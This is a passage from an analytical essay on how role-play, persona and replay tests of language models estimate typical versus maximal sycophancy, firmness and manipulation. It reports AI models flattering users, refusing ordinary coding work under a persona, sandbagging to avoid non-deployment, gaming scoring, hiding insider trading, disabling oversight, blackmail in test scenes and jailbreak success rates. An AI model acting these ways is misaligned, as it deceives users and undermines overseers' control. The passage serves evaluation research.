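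An instruction not to be sycophantic lowered the sycophancy scores of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, though not to 0, but raised Llama 4 Scout's score. The instruction worked least well when the user sounded most certain, which is when a model most needs to be firm.

Describing a procedure worked better than describing a character. Bhalla and Gligorić gave the models ten worked examples in which the answer considers first what the user suggests, then what would follow if the user had suggested the opposite, and finally what general knowledge supports. Without the procedure, when users sounded most certain, Opus scored 1.40, which means it gave an answer about 25 times as often to users who favoured it as to users who opposed it. With the procedure, the score fell to 0.02, so the user's opinion made almost no difference.

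The comparison isn't quite fair, because the models had to answer the plain instruction in a single word, whereas the procedure gave them examples and space to reason. Space to reason might have improved the results of the plain instruction too. Claude Haiku 4.5 already tended to contradict confident users, which isn't good judgement either, and the procedure strengthened that tendency. Its score of −0.37 means it was less than half as likely to give an answer when the user supported it.

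An instruction against sycophancy can reduce wrong answers without making a model firmer. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), such an instruction reduced switches from a correct to an incorrect answer by up to 6.5 percentage points. But for two of the three models, switches from a correct to an uncertain answer increased, by up to 9.4 points. An evaluator who counted only wrong answers would miss that some models had partly replaced giving in with hedging.

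### An explicit instruction compared with a goal

Evaluators can also give a model a goal and see what it does to reach it. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). Gemini 3 Pro talked to members of the public about policy questions, with a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. In one condition, the system prompt contained instructions to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In the other, it contained only the goal.

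At least one of eight manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when the researchers asked for them, and in 8.8% when they gave it only the goal. The maximal behaviour here is the more harmful one, so a test that used only the explicit instruction would have made the model look about three and a half times as manipulative as a test that used only the goal.

Neither figure cleanly measures typical or maximal behaviour. When the researchers gave the model a goal without asking for the listed tactics, they also told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation, so the rate might have been higher than 8.8% without that warning. Most real users don't give a chatbot a hidden agenda, so 8.8% isn't a typical rate for ordinary use. And 30.3% may not be the maximum, because more than two thirds of the replies contained none of the listed tactics even when the researchers asked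 for them.

In these conversations, the model changed people's views on policy more than written information cards did. The explicit instruction changed what the model wrote, but the additional tactics did not make it significantly more persuasive than it was under the other prompt. A stern tone can likewise leave the substance of an answer unchanged.

### Personas that fall short or backfire

A persona that reliably brought out the maximum of some behaviour should do so in different models. In *The Librarian Who Refused to Code*, Salomon, Israel and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 twelve programming tasks and ran each task five times under each of four prompts. One prompt had no persona, two described software engineers, and one described a research librarian called Linnea. Her biography didn't mention programming or tell the model to decline anything.

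| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Replies with a disclaimer in character | 55 of 60 | 0 of 59 |
| Replies with no code | 12 of 60 | 0 of 59 |
| Share of code tests passed, no persona | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Share of code tests passed, librarian | 0.67 | 0.95 |

Opus often explained that it was a librarian rather than a programmer, and it wrote no code in a fifth of its replies. GPT-5.5 wrote the code as usual. Salomon and colleagues interpret the persona as a soft instruction that competes with the model's default helpfulness, and suggest that Opus often follows the persona while GPT-5.5 follows its default. They didn't examine how this happens in either model, and they decided to count disclaimers and missing code only after noticing the behaviour, so the study needs to be repeated with these counts planned in advance.

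GPT-5.5 did respond to the persona of Ron, one of the engineers, whose biography mentioned that his code tends to run short. With this persona, its replies became 25% shorter and Opus's 30% shorter. Both models responded when the description named a trait, but only Opus inferred that a librarian might not write code. A persona that only implies firmness could therefore make one model firmer but not another, even if both would follow an explicit instruction to be firm.

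Opus's refusals are also little evidence of firmness in the strict sense, because nobody repeated the request. The model might have written the code if the user had asked once more.

Other personas have the opposite of their intended effect. *LUDOBENCH* (Jain and Kumar, 2026) tested six models on 480 positions from Ludo, a race game in which a player captures an opponent's piece by landing on it, sending it back to the start. In one set of 40 positions, the player chooses between capturing a piece and moving to a safe square. Claude 3.5 Haiku captured in 66% of them without a persona and in 88% when told to play safely.

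Haiku may have treated removing an opponent's piece as a way to make the board safer. If so, it followed the instruction but interpreted "safely" differently from the researchers. The difference could also be due to chance, because it amounts to about nine positions and is the most striking of many comparisons. Most other personas had only weak effects. Jain and Kumar found the strongest effects overall with the "greedy" persona, perhaps because it gave a concrete aim, advancing towards home, instead of a general style.

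These results make it hard to call an instructed score a maximum. If a persona can have no effect, or the opposite of the intended one, testing a single persona gives only a lower limit on the model's maximum firmness. A low score may reflect a poorly worded persona rather than a model that can't be firm.

### Characters that suspect a test

A persona may also affect whether the model treats a conversation as a test. When Brennan and Cheong asked their seventeen characters a set of standard questions, the characters often remarked that somebody was evaluating them. The most vocal, a sceptical character described as wary of exploitation, called the questions a "lightning round" and asked whether the evaluator was "cataloging my ethical framework".

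This could mean that the persona made the model better at recognising tests. It could also mean that the model recognised the test equally well under every persona but mentioned it only when playing a suspicious character. Or the model may just have been writing what a suspicious character would say, in which case it would accuse ordinary users of testing it too. Evaluators could check this last possibility by giving the character real users' questions.

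Brennan and Cheong regard the observation as illustrative, because each character answered each question only once and answered them all in one continuous conversation, where suspicion could build up from one question to the next. They propose asking each question several times in fresh conversations and measuring how often each character becomes suspicious. Until somebody does this, an evaluator who compares a sceptical persona with the default can't tell whether a difference in firmness comes from the sceptical character or from a belief that the conversation is a test.

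### Firmness or obedience?

When a model told to be firm holds its position, the result might reflect how firm the model is or how well it follows instructions. If it reflects only instruction-following, instructed scores should not help predict how models behave by default. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found something close to this for risk aversion in two Llama models, which had very different defaults but both followed instructions closely.

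SYCON-Bench's results for pushback are different. In debates, the 11 models' scores ranged from 0.83 to 4.97 turns with the ordinary prompt, but only from 3.87 to 4.95 with the Andrew persona. The persona removed most of the differences between models, as maximal conditions are supposed to do, but hardly changed their order. The rank correlation between the models' published scores under the two prompts is about 0.90 in the debates and about 0.85 in the stereotype conversations, where the models had no assigned side to defend.

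The persona therefore distorted the average level much more than the ranking, at least for these models. But the ranking could still reflect how well the models follow instructions. Larger models tend to be better at that, as at most things, and may have come out ahead under both prompts for that reason.

A better test would include conversations in which the model should give way. Suppose an evaluator tells a model "You never back down" and tests it on two sets of conversations. In one set, the user objects to a correct answer, and in the other, the user points out a mistake the model has made. The figures below are invented.

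| | Model holds when the user is wrong | Model holds when the user is right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 60% | 20% | 40 points |
| Persona, first possible result | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| Persona, second possible result | 90% | 20% | 70 points |

The persona would score 90% in both cases if the test included only mistaken users. In the first case, the persona makes the model keep its answers more often, including wrong ones, as expected if the model is obeying "never back down". In the second, the model resists bad objections more often but still accepts good ones, even though it was instructed to accept none. Its responses must therefore depend on its own assessment of who is right, so the 90% shows how firm it can be when firmness is justified.

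This comparison depends on how the persona is worded. If the prompt told the model to hold its position only when it was correct, the second result could also come from obedience, though the model would still have to judge correctly whether it was right to obey the prompt. *FIGS* already treats resisting empty pressure and yielding to valid reasons as separate skills, so an evaluator could run it with and without a persona and see which score changes.

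## Do test results match what models do in ordinary use?

An artificial test can still give accurate results. To check, researchers have to compare them with real conversations, much as psychologists checked role-plays by telephoning their subjects some weeks later. Developers of language models are better placed to do this, because they have records of millions of conversations with people who weren't taking part in a test.

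A fair comparison between tests and ordinary use needs the same version of the model, the same definition of firmness, and a sample of real conversations that weren't selected for difficulty. As with role-play tests of people, a test might estimate the average rate accurately but rank the models wrongly, or the reverse. An accurate ranking is enough for a company choosing between two models, but a developer who wants to know how many users will receive flattery needs an accurate rate.

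No study described here compares models' results on a role-play test of firmness with their behaviour in ordinary use, and none reports a correlation for models like the 0.42 between people's typical and maximum job performance. Less direct evidence comes from studies that measured resistance and sycophancy in real conversations, and from studies that compared other kinds of test with live traffic.

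### How often do models resist or flatter real users?

Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *Values in the Wild*, studied how Anthropic's chatbot Claude responded to the values its users expressed. They took a random sample of 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They kept the 308,210 in which the replies depended more on interpretation than on facts. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read and classified the conversations, and no person saw them.

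Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of these conversations and mildly supported them in 14.5%. It resisted them in 5.4%. The resistance was mild in 2.4% of conversations, where Claude subtly introduced other values, and strong in 3.0%, where it promoted opposing values or refused a request. In another 6.6%, Claude acknowledged the user's concern but reframed it by suggesting a different way to see it. If reframing counts as resistance, the rate rises to 12.0%.

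It is hard to turn these rates into a measure of firmness. The category of strong resistance combines refusal with pushback, and it mostly applied when users wanted harmful or explicit content. Huang and colleagues also left out conversations that turned mainly on facts, which would include most disputes like the one about glass. And the rate depends on how often users gave Claude a reason to resist. If Claude never resisted without a reason, then

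share of conversations with resistance = share that called for it × share of those in which Claude resisted.

If 6% of the conversations called for resistance, Claude resisted in 90% of those. If 20% did, it resisted in only 27%.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) comes closer to measuring pushback. The researchers sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from different users, and found 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to judge whether the replies were sycophantic, based on whether Claude was willing to push back, kept its position when challenged, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly.

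Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships made up 12% of the total and about a third of the sycophantic ones (0.12 × 0.25 / 0.09 ≈ 0.33). A test that covered Anthropic's nine subject areas equally would give spirituality too much weight.

Sycophancy was also twice as common when users pushed back (18%) as when they didn't (9%). Pressure probably explains some of this difference. But people often push back because the model has just disagreed with them, so these conversations may have been harder from the start.

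The 9% figure is a much better estimate of typical behaviour than a score from invented prompts, at least when people are seeking personal advice. But the estimate relies on one Claude model grading others, and people checked only a small subset of its verdicts. The published rates also describe Claude in general, so they can't be compared directly with a test of one version.

### The GPT-4o rollback

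On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the system prompt on the night of 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the testing before the release. Results from offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. A small number of real users tried the update in an A/B test, which compares two versions on live traffic, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded positively.

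None of the tests OpenAI required for release measured sycophancy, so the episode doesn't show that a sycophancy test gave the wrong answer. The A/B test used the right model and real conversations, but it recorded whether people approved of the replies, and people often approve of flattery. OpenAI thinks training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings helped make the model sycophantic.

Users' approval can mislead in more serious cases too. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* reports that an Anthropic analysis of 1.5 million conversations found rare cases where Claude undermined people's ability to make their own decisions. The people affected rated those conversations positively at first.

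The rollback also shows why a comparison requires knowing the exact model version. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, all under the same name, so a test score for "GPT-4o" from March 2025 might not have described the model people were using at the end of April.

### Sycophancy offline and in live traffic

After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports offline and live results for gpt-5-main, the faster of the two main GPT-5 models. The offline test used a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad reply. On this test, gpt-5-main had a sycophancy score of 0.052, 64% lower than GPT-4o's 0.145. In early A/B tests, which randomly sampled replies to real users, sycophancy was less common with gpt-5-main by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

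The test correctly predicted which model would be less sycophantic, and roughly by how much. The average rates can't be compared, because OpenAI published only the percentage fall in sycophancy in live traffic. The evidence about ranking is also weak, because with two models a random guess would be right half the time. A third model, gpt-5-thinking, scored even better offline (0.040), but there is no live figure to compare it with.

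OpenAI had also trained the GPT-5 models to reduce a sycophancy score on conversations resembling real traffic. If the same kind of automated grader produced that score and the later offline and live measurements, the models may have partly learned to write replies that the grader scores well. The offline and live results would then agree even if people reading the replies noticed a smaller improvement than the scores showed.

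### Deliberately hard test cases

In October 2025, OpenAI published a wider comparison for conversations with people in distress. Such conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so a random sample of 100,000 messages would contain about ten. OpenAI therefore also tests its models on conversations chosen because they are likely to produce bad replies, with more than a thousand in each of three areas.

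The table compares the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with the version that replaced it in October. A failure is a reply that doesn't fully meet OpenAI's standards.

| Area | Failures in hard test, August | Failures in hard test, October | Fall in hard test | Estimated fall in live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 73% | 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% | 61% | 65% |
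| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 3% | 94% | About 80% |

The failure rates in the hard tests do not show how often the models fail in ordinary use, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) warns readers not to treat them as if they did. The October version was better in all three areas in both the tests and live traffic, but for psychosis and emotional reliance the improvement was considerably larger in the tests.

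The choice of test cases could explain this. OpenAI built the new tests around conversations that its existing models handled badly, so a new model that was equally bad overall, but in different conversations, would look like an improvement. The live comparison doesn't have this problem. Self-harm is the exception to the pattern, but OpenAI introduced other safeguards at the same time, and these may account for part of the improvement in live traffic.

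The live estimates aren't exact either, because a classifier has to find the relevant conversations first. Suppose 100 messages in a million show signs of psychosis, and a classifier detects 90 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. It will flag about 1,090 messages, only 8% of them correctly. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough real cases, and that its estimates may change materially.

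Anthropic uses hard cases similarly. To test Claude Opus 4.7, its researchers had the model continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, as though it had written the earlier replies itself. In conversations about relationships, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. Anthropic calls these conditions deliberately adverse, since a model tends to stay consistent with what it seems to have said already. The result is therefore evidence about which version resists sycophancy better under adverse conditions, but it doesn't measure how often users of either version receive sycophantic replies.

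### Replaying ordinary conversations

A developer can avoid choosing hard cases by replaying a random sample of real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested this method on four releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 series, with about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026:

1. They sampled conversations with the model already in use and cut each one off after a message from the user.
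2. The unreleased model wrote the next reply.
3. An automated grader checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as disallowed sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool.
4. After the release, the same grader checked the new model's real conversations, and the researchers compared the two rates.

The predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairings of a model release with a kind of misbehaviour. But a forecast would produce a high correlation even if it captured only that some kinds of misbehaviour are many times more common than others. The figure also describes how well the method ranks kinds of misbehaviour rather than models.

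The predictions of change are better evidence about ranking models, because they concern whether a new model will misbehave more or less than the one before. Williams and colleagues compared replayed conversations with OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts that had previously caused misbehaviour. In 13 cases, the true rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replayed conversations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these, and the challenging prompts in only 7, which is about chance. With so few cases, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, at about 67% to 99% for replayed conversations and 29% to 77% for the challenging prompts.

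Challenging Prompts come from real users, so using authentic prompts isn't enough to make a test predictive. How evaluators select the prompts also matters. The sensitive-conversation tests correctly predicted the direction of change, but OpenAI had set out to improve the behaviour it was testing, and the changes were large.

Average rates estimated from the replayed conversations were usually within a factor of two to five of the true rates. The prediction for "calculator hacking", a form of misbehaviour in which a model games the way its work is scored, was much further off. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 and later found 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product, including tools that the software did not reproduce exactly. The method was also no more accurate overall than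 assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, but it introduced errors where the rate changed little.

Models mentioned being tested about as rarely in replayed conversations as in real ones, so replay handles that problem well. It is less suited to measuring firmness, because the new model writes only one reply. Suppose a user disputes a correct answer, the old model gives in, and the user asks a further question. The new model receives a conversation in which it has apparently already conceded. If it would never have conceded, the replay makes it look less firm than it is. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in early trials with several simulated turns, but they were predicting other kinds of misbehaviour, which may depend less on earlier turns.

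### Simulated and real users

In a test of firmness, a simulated user that gives up sooner than a real person will make the model look too firm, while one that argues more cleverly than most people may make it look too yielding.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, compared simulated people with real ones, although in psychology experiments rather than chats. Ten models took the place of the participants in 12 published studies, with 6,588 simulated participants for each model under each way of describing the part. For each statistical test, the researchers calculated the probability that the real and the simulated participants supported the same conclusion. In the simplest case this is

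agreement = h · a + (1 − h) · (1 − a),

where h is the probability, given the human data, that an effect exists, and a is the same probability given the simulated data. If h is 0.95 and a is 0.10, agreement is 0.14. Average agreement ranged from 0.36 to 0.59 depending on the model and the description, so the simulated participants often led to a different conclusion. They were worse at reproducing the size of the effects. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than unrelated results, their scores ran from about 0 to 0.29.

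Telling the models to act as human participants didn't help much. Compared with no description, the instruction lowered agreement on the conclusions in eight of the ten models, mostly by small amounts. It brought the size of the effects closer to the human results in five models and further from them in the other five. More detailed backstories improved some effects and worsened others. The errors vary in direction, so an evaluator can't correct for them by adjusting every score the same way.

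These experiments covered matters such as gambling choices and sharing money, so they don't show how a simulated user would behave in an argument with a chatbot. Anthropic's analysis of personal guidance suggests that real users criticise Claude's first assessment or give it many one-sided details. The scripted user in SYCON-Bench's debates instead repeated the same objection without giving a reason. A model might keep its position when an objection is merely repeated, but change it after hearing ten plausible details about a selfish boyfriend. The script would then make the model look firmer than it is.

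How often users push back can shift the result in the opposite direction. Users pushed back in 21% of conversations about relationships and 15% on average in other areas, but in many tests the simulated user objects every time. If the rates in Anthropic's sample carried over to such a test, it would find sycophancy in about 18% of conversations, twice the overall rate, even if the simulated users were otherwise perfectly realistic.

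Using real participants avoids some of these problems. Akbulut and colleagues recruited 10,101 people for experiments on manipulation, partly because they thought the limited realism of simulated users restricted what such tests could show. The results differed between public policy, finance and health, and between Britain, the United States and India, so one kind of simulated user would have been a poor substitute for all the participants. However, the participants were paid to discuss an assigned topic, and people discussing a problem of their own might argue harder.

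### What models report about themselves

Asking a model how firm it is would take much less work than observing it. Models' answers to human personality questionnaires don't reliably predict their behaviour, but this could be because the questions were written for people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tested this possibility with 300 questions about things that chatbots do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of the 25 models answered every question 30 times.

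The answers were consistent and fell into five broad traits. Contreras then gave the models 20 ordinary-looking prompts, collected 2,500 replies, and had 151 people rate a sample of them on the same traits. Three language models rated all the replies. The table gives correlations across the 25 models.

| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Model ratings and human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts to the user and engages) | 0.18 | 0.59 |
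| Deference (keeps to the request, withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses ambiguous requests) | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original and opinionated) | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (adds preambles and disclaimers) | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

Guardedness is the trait closest to refusal, and the models' self-descriptions were not useful for ranking them on it. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly above average. The ranking of the models also depended on the form of the question. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios with four possible answers, the models came out in an unrelated order (average correlation −0.07).

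Contreras's results make a strong relation between self-reports and behaviour unlikely, though a wider sample might reveal a weak one. The sample of behaviour may have been too narrow, since only four of the 20 prompts concerned guardedness and none came from real traffic. The number of models is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for guardedness runs from −0.49 to 0.16. But people and model judges agreed fairly well about which models were guarded, so the replies did contain stable differences, and the self-reports did not match them.

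The study also gives a reason to be cautious about automated graders. Self-reported responsiveness correlated 0.53 with ratings by language models, but only 0.18 with ratings by people. Contreras treats this as suggestive, because it rests on one statistical test with 25 models. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on language models to grade both test replies and real conversations. If those graders share a bias, test results could closely match live results while both differed from what human readers would find.

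Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that questionnaires are especially misleading about agents, which are models connected to software that lets them act. They criticise tests in which a model is given a few sentences describing a situation and asked what it would do. To predict an agent's behaviour from these answers, an evaluator has to assume that the model behaves the same way when its inputs, possible actions, interactions with its surroundings and internal processing are all different.

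Their example concerns a model that learns it will soon be replaced. The questionnaire prompt states this, adds that the model could secretly copy itself, and asks whether it would. A real agent would receive a cheerful email about tomorrow's upgrade, mixed in with office messages about lunch and a fire safety policy. Unlike the model answering the questionnaire, it would have to notice that the email concerned itself and think of making a copy without anyone suggesting it.

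These differences mean that an agent might not act in line with the model's answers, but they don't show that it usually acts differently. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concede that whether it does is still an open empirical question. A questionnaire could also misjudge how often agents misbehave and still rank them correctly, although Contreras's results for chatbots give little reason to expect a correct ranking.

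Their argument is weaker against tests of conversation. When a model in a scenario role-play answers a customer of the furniture shop Larkfield, it writes a reply that a real customer could receive, rather than a description of what it would do. The objection about inputs still applies, because the model learns from the prompt that the records show no promise of a refund. A deployed assistant would have to search the records itself while the customer insisted that the promise was there.

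## Which role-play tests measure typical behaviour, and which maximal?

The stern-examiner role-play prompt specifies firmness, whereas the Larkfield one leaves the model to decide how firm to be. The three conditions that Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli set out for people can be used to sort such tests. A test is closer to measuring maximal behaviour if the model can detect that it is being tested, if the prompt specifies the behaviour to be scored, and if the episode is short. The entries below are judgements about the usual version of each format.

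| Format | Can the model tell it is a test? | Does the prompt ask for the behaviour? | Is it short? | What it mostly measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed real conversation | Rarely | No | Yes, one reply | Typical |
| Plain chat written by an evaluator | Sometimes | No | Usually | Roughly typical |
| Simulated user, no persona | Less often if the messages are lifelike | No | Not always | Typical, for users who argue like the simulated one |
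| Scenario with an everyday task | Often | No | Usually | Roughly typical, for products with a similar prompt |
| Scenario with a goal to reach at all costs | Often | Nearly | Varies | Maximal, usually in the harmful direction |
| Instructed persona | Depends on the persona | Yes | Usually | Maximal, in the direction the persona suggests |

Whether a role-play test measures typical or maximal behaviour depends most on the instruction given to the model. A single sentence about being sceptical eliminated conformity in all three models Bose tested, whereas recognising a test can make a model look either better or worse.

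Scenarios need two rows because a prompt can push the model towards a behaviour without describing a character. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a critique by researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute, describes a test in which the model had the goal of making public transport more efficient. The prompt added that nothing else mattered and that the model must achieve its goal "at all costs". The model then found information that its developers wanted something else and that it could disable an oversight mechanism. Nobody had told the model to be ruthless, but "at all costs" has much the same effect.

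Tests that combine formats can be hard to classify as typical or maximal. Suppose an evaluator gives the model the examiner persona and has a simulated user object ten times. The persona pushes the score towards the model's maximum firmness, while the user applies more pressure than most real people would. The score might happen to be close to the model's ordinary firmness, but the evaluator couldn't know that.

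### What takes the place of effort?

In people, the three conditions work by raising effort. Language models have no obvious counterpart to this. They don't get bored by repetition, and no study described here suggests that they put less effort into resisting users in ordinary use than in tests. The closest thing to effort may be the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite an experiment in which software that structured a model's reasoning raised its success at an arithmetic puzzle from about 7% to as much as 74%. But developers and users usually control how much a model reasons, and more reasoning could lead it either to keep its answer or to drop it.

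Models can also perform below their ability. Summerfield and colleagues describe a test in which a model did worse at mathematics after reading that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the answers right. A cashier might work slowly on a quiet afternoon because nobody is asking for more, but the model's score fell because of a sentence in its prompt.

In language models, instructions, cues and the preceding conversation therefore play the role that effort plays in people. An instruction changes which reply fits the prompt. A cue such as an alarming tool name can change the reply even though it isn't an instruction. Each reply also depends on the earlier conversation, so the length of a test matters differently for models than for people.

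Suppose that a model gives way to any one objection with probability q, and that q stays the same throughout the conversation. Then

chance of holding out against n objections = (1 − q)^n.

If q is 5%, the model holds its position in 95% of tests with one objection but only 60% of tests with ten. The model looks firmer in the short test because it has fewer chances to give way. In practice, q probably changes during the conversation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite evidence that models become less reliable over long exchanges, partly because earlier mistakes make further ones more likely. But a model that has defended its answer three times may keep defending it.

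People are likely to score higher when told to do their best, because trying harder usually helps. But they sometimes choke under pressure, and Klehe and Latham report that maximal conditions improved performance in two laboratory experiments but not in a third. Evaluators can't use effort to predict how an instruction will change a model's score, so they need separate evidence that telling a model to be firm makes it firmer.

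### What follows from an instructed result?

Suppose an evaluator tells a model to be firm and puts it through 100 disputes in which the user is wrong. The model gives way in 40 of them. It seems to follow that the model would give way at least as often without the instruction, but the argument needs three premises:

1. With the instruction, the model gives way in 40% of these disputes.
2. The instruction doesn't make the model less firm on average over these disputes.
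3. The comparison without the instruction uses the same model and the same disputes, and nothing else in the prompt changes.

If all three are true, then

share of disputes in which the model gives way without the instruction ≥ 40%.

Suppose the model gives way in only 5 of the 100 disputes. By the same argument, its rate without the instruction could be anywhere from 5% to 100%. The evaluator has learned that the model can hold firm when told to, but almost nothing about whether it usually does. An instructed test is therefore informative about default behaviour mainly when the model does badly. The same was true of role-plays of assertiveness, where giving way in a scene was stronger evidence about a person than standing firm.

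The 40% is an estimate from 100 disputes, with a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 50%, so a cautious evaluator would conclude only that the default rate is at least 31%.

Evaluators can easily overlook the requirement to use the same disputes. If they chose hard cases, the model might, even without the instruction, give way in 40% of them and in 10% of the disputes real users bring. A change of format can matter as much as a change of topic. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a study in which models usually refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried out the same requests when connected to software that let them act. Nobody had used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get a model to do what its developers trained it not to do. An instructed score from a chat therefore sets no limit on how the same model behaves as an agent.

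The premise about the instruction is the weakest, because several experiments contradict it. When Hong and colleagues told Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-v3 not to be sycophantic, the models gave way sooner in debates, perhaps because this conflicted with the instruction to defend an assigned side. A similar instruction made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. In a test unrelated to firmness, Claude 3.5 Haiku captured more pieces in Ludo when told to play safely.

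Whether the premise fails sometimes depends on what counts as firmness. If hedging counts as giving way, an instruction that replaces wrong answers with uncertain ones, as in the Chinese study of factual questions, may make a model less firm overall. The premise can also hold for pushback but fail for refusal. Bose's sceptical persona, for example, eliminated conformity but reduced refusals.

An evaluator can allow for such reversals by weakening the premise. If an instruction lowers average firmness by at most d, then

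share that gives way without the instruction ≥ share that gives way with it − d.

In the debates, Llama 3.1 8B held its position for an average of 2.44 turns out of five with the ordinary prompt and 1.76 with the instruction not to be sycophantic. As a share of the five turns, d was (2.44 − 1.76) / 5 ≈ 0.14. Subtracting 14 percentage points from the result in the example would lower the limit from 40% to 26%. The conclusion would still be useful, but d could be larger with another model or a worse prompt.

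An evaluator can check the premise by running the same disputes without the instruction, but that measures the default rate directly and makes the argument unnecessary. The argument is useful mainly to readers of published results that include only an instructed condition, or to evaluators who have checked the premise on a small sample and are willing to assume it holds for the rest. If the premise hasn't been checked, the fact that a model gave way even when told to be firm is a reason to suspect that it is weak by default, but doesn't prove it.

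### When is the maximum the right target?

The same argument works in the other direction for harmful behaviour. If pressing a model towards harm never makes it less harmful, its rate of harm under pressure is an upper limit on its rate without pressure in the same situations. Akbulut and colleagues' results are consistent with this: Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often when told to than when it was only given a goal. A low rate under heavy pressure is therefore reassuring, but a high rate shows only that the harm can occur, not that it is common without pressure.

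For some risks, developers need to know whether the harm can occur. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company tests its models' hacking skills without the safeguards it adds to released versions, to measure what the underlying model can do. The company would learn little from a test of typical behaviour, because most users never ask for help with an attack and it would still need to know what happens when somebody does.

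Maximal tests can also reveal rare behaviour that random sampling would miss. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of something that happens with probability p, a tester needs about

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

runs. If a model does something dangerous in one ordinary conversation in 100,000, the tester needs to read about 300,000 conversations. If a pressured scene raises the rate to 20%, 14 runs are enough.

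She can't work out the everyday rate from the 20% alone, because the test doesn't measure how often situations like the scene arise. Suppose the dangerous behaviour occurs only in such situations, and in 20% of them. If one conversation in a thousand resembles the scene, users will encounter the behaviour in one conversation in 5,000. If only one in ten million does, they will encounter it in one in 50 million. A headline that a model "blackmails people 20% of the time" would confuse the rate within a scene with the rate in use.

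Some researchers acknowledge this limit in their own tests. Summerfield and colleagues cite a study in which a model managing a fictional share portfolio traded on inside information and then hid this from its manager. Those who ran the study called the result an existence proof and declined to estimate how likely the behaviour was in practice.

A worst-case test that finds nothing is harder to interpret. If no harm occurs in 100 runs, the true rate for that scene is probably below about 3%, but a different prompt might get a different result. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young report that a jailbreak that gradually escalated the conversation succeeded in 56% of attempts against GPT-4, and that a later method averaged over 80% within ten attempts against models including GPT-4o. A tester who had tried only blunt requests would have reported a much lower maximum. The maximum can also be hidden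 when the model recognises the test. Claude Opus 4 committed blackmail far less often in runs where it called the scene a test, so in an obviously artificial scene, pressure may make harm more likely while the artificiality makes it less likely.

Worst-case testers also disagree with their critics about how much evidence they need. Summerfield and colleagues argue against relying on anecdotes, even when the worst case is what matters. They give the example of a tennis player who calls a good serve out. She may be a cheat, or she may have misjudged one ball, and spectators could tell which only from a pattern of such calls. This is a good objection to inferring a tendency from a single transcript. It is weaker against the claim that the behaviour is possible, because one wrong call shows that the player can make one. Even for that claim, repeating the test helps, at least to rule out a software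 fault or a misread transcript.

They also argue that a model that does harm only when told to is less dangerous than one that tends to do harm, since people can give an obedient model better instructions. That is true when the people giving the instructions mean well, but a model's obedience offers no protection against a fraudster, and maximal behaviour under instruction matters most in that situation.

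### Does it matter that the scene is fiction?

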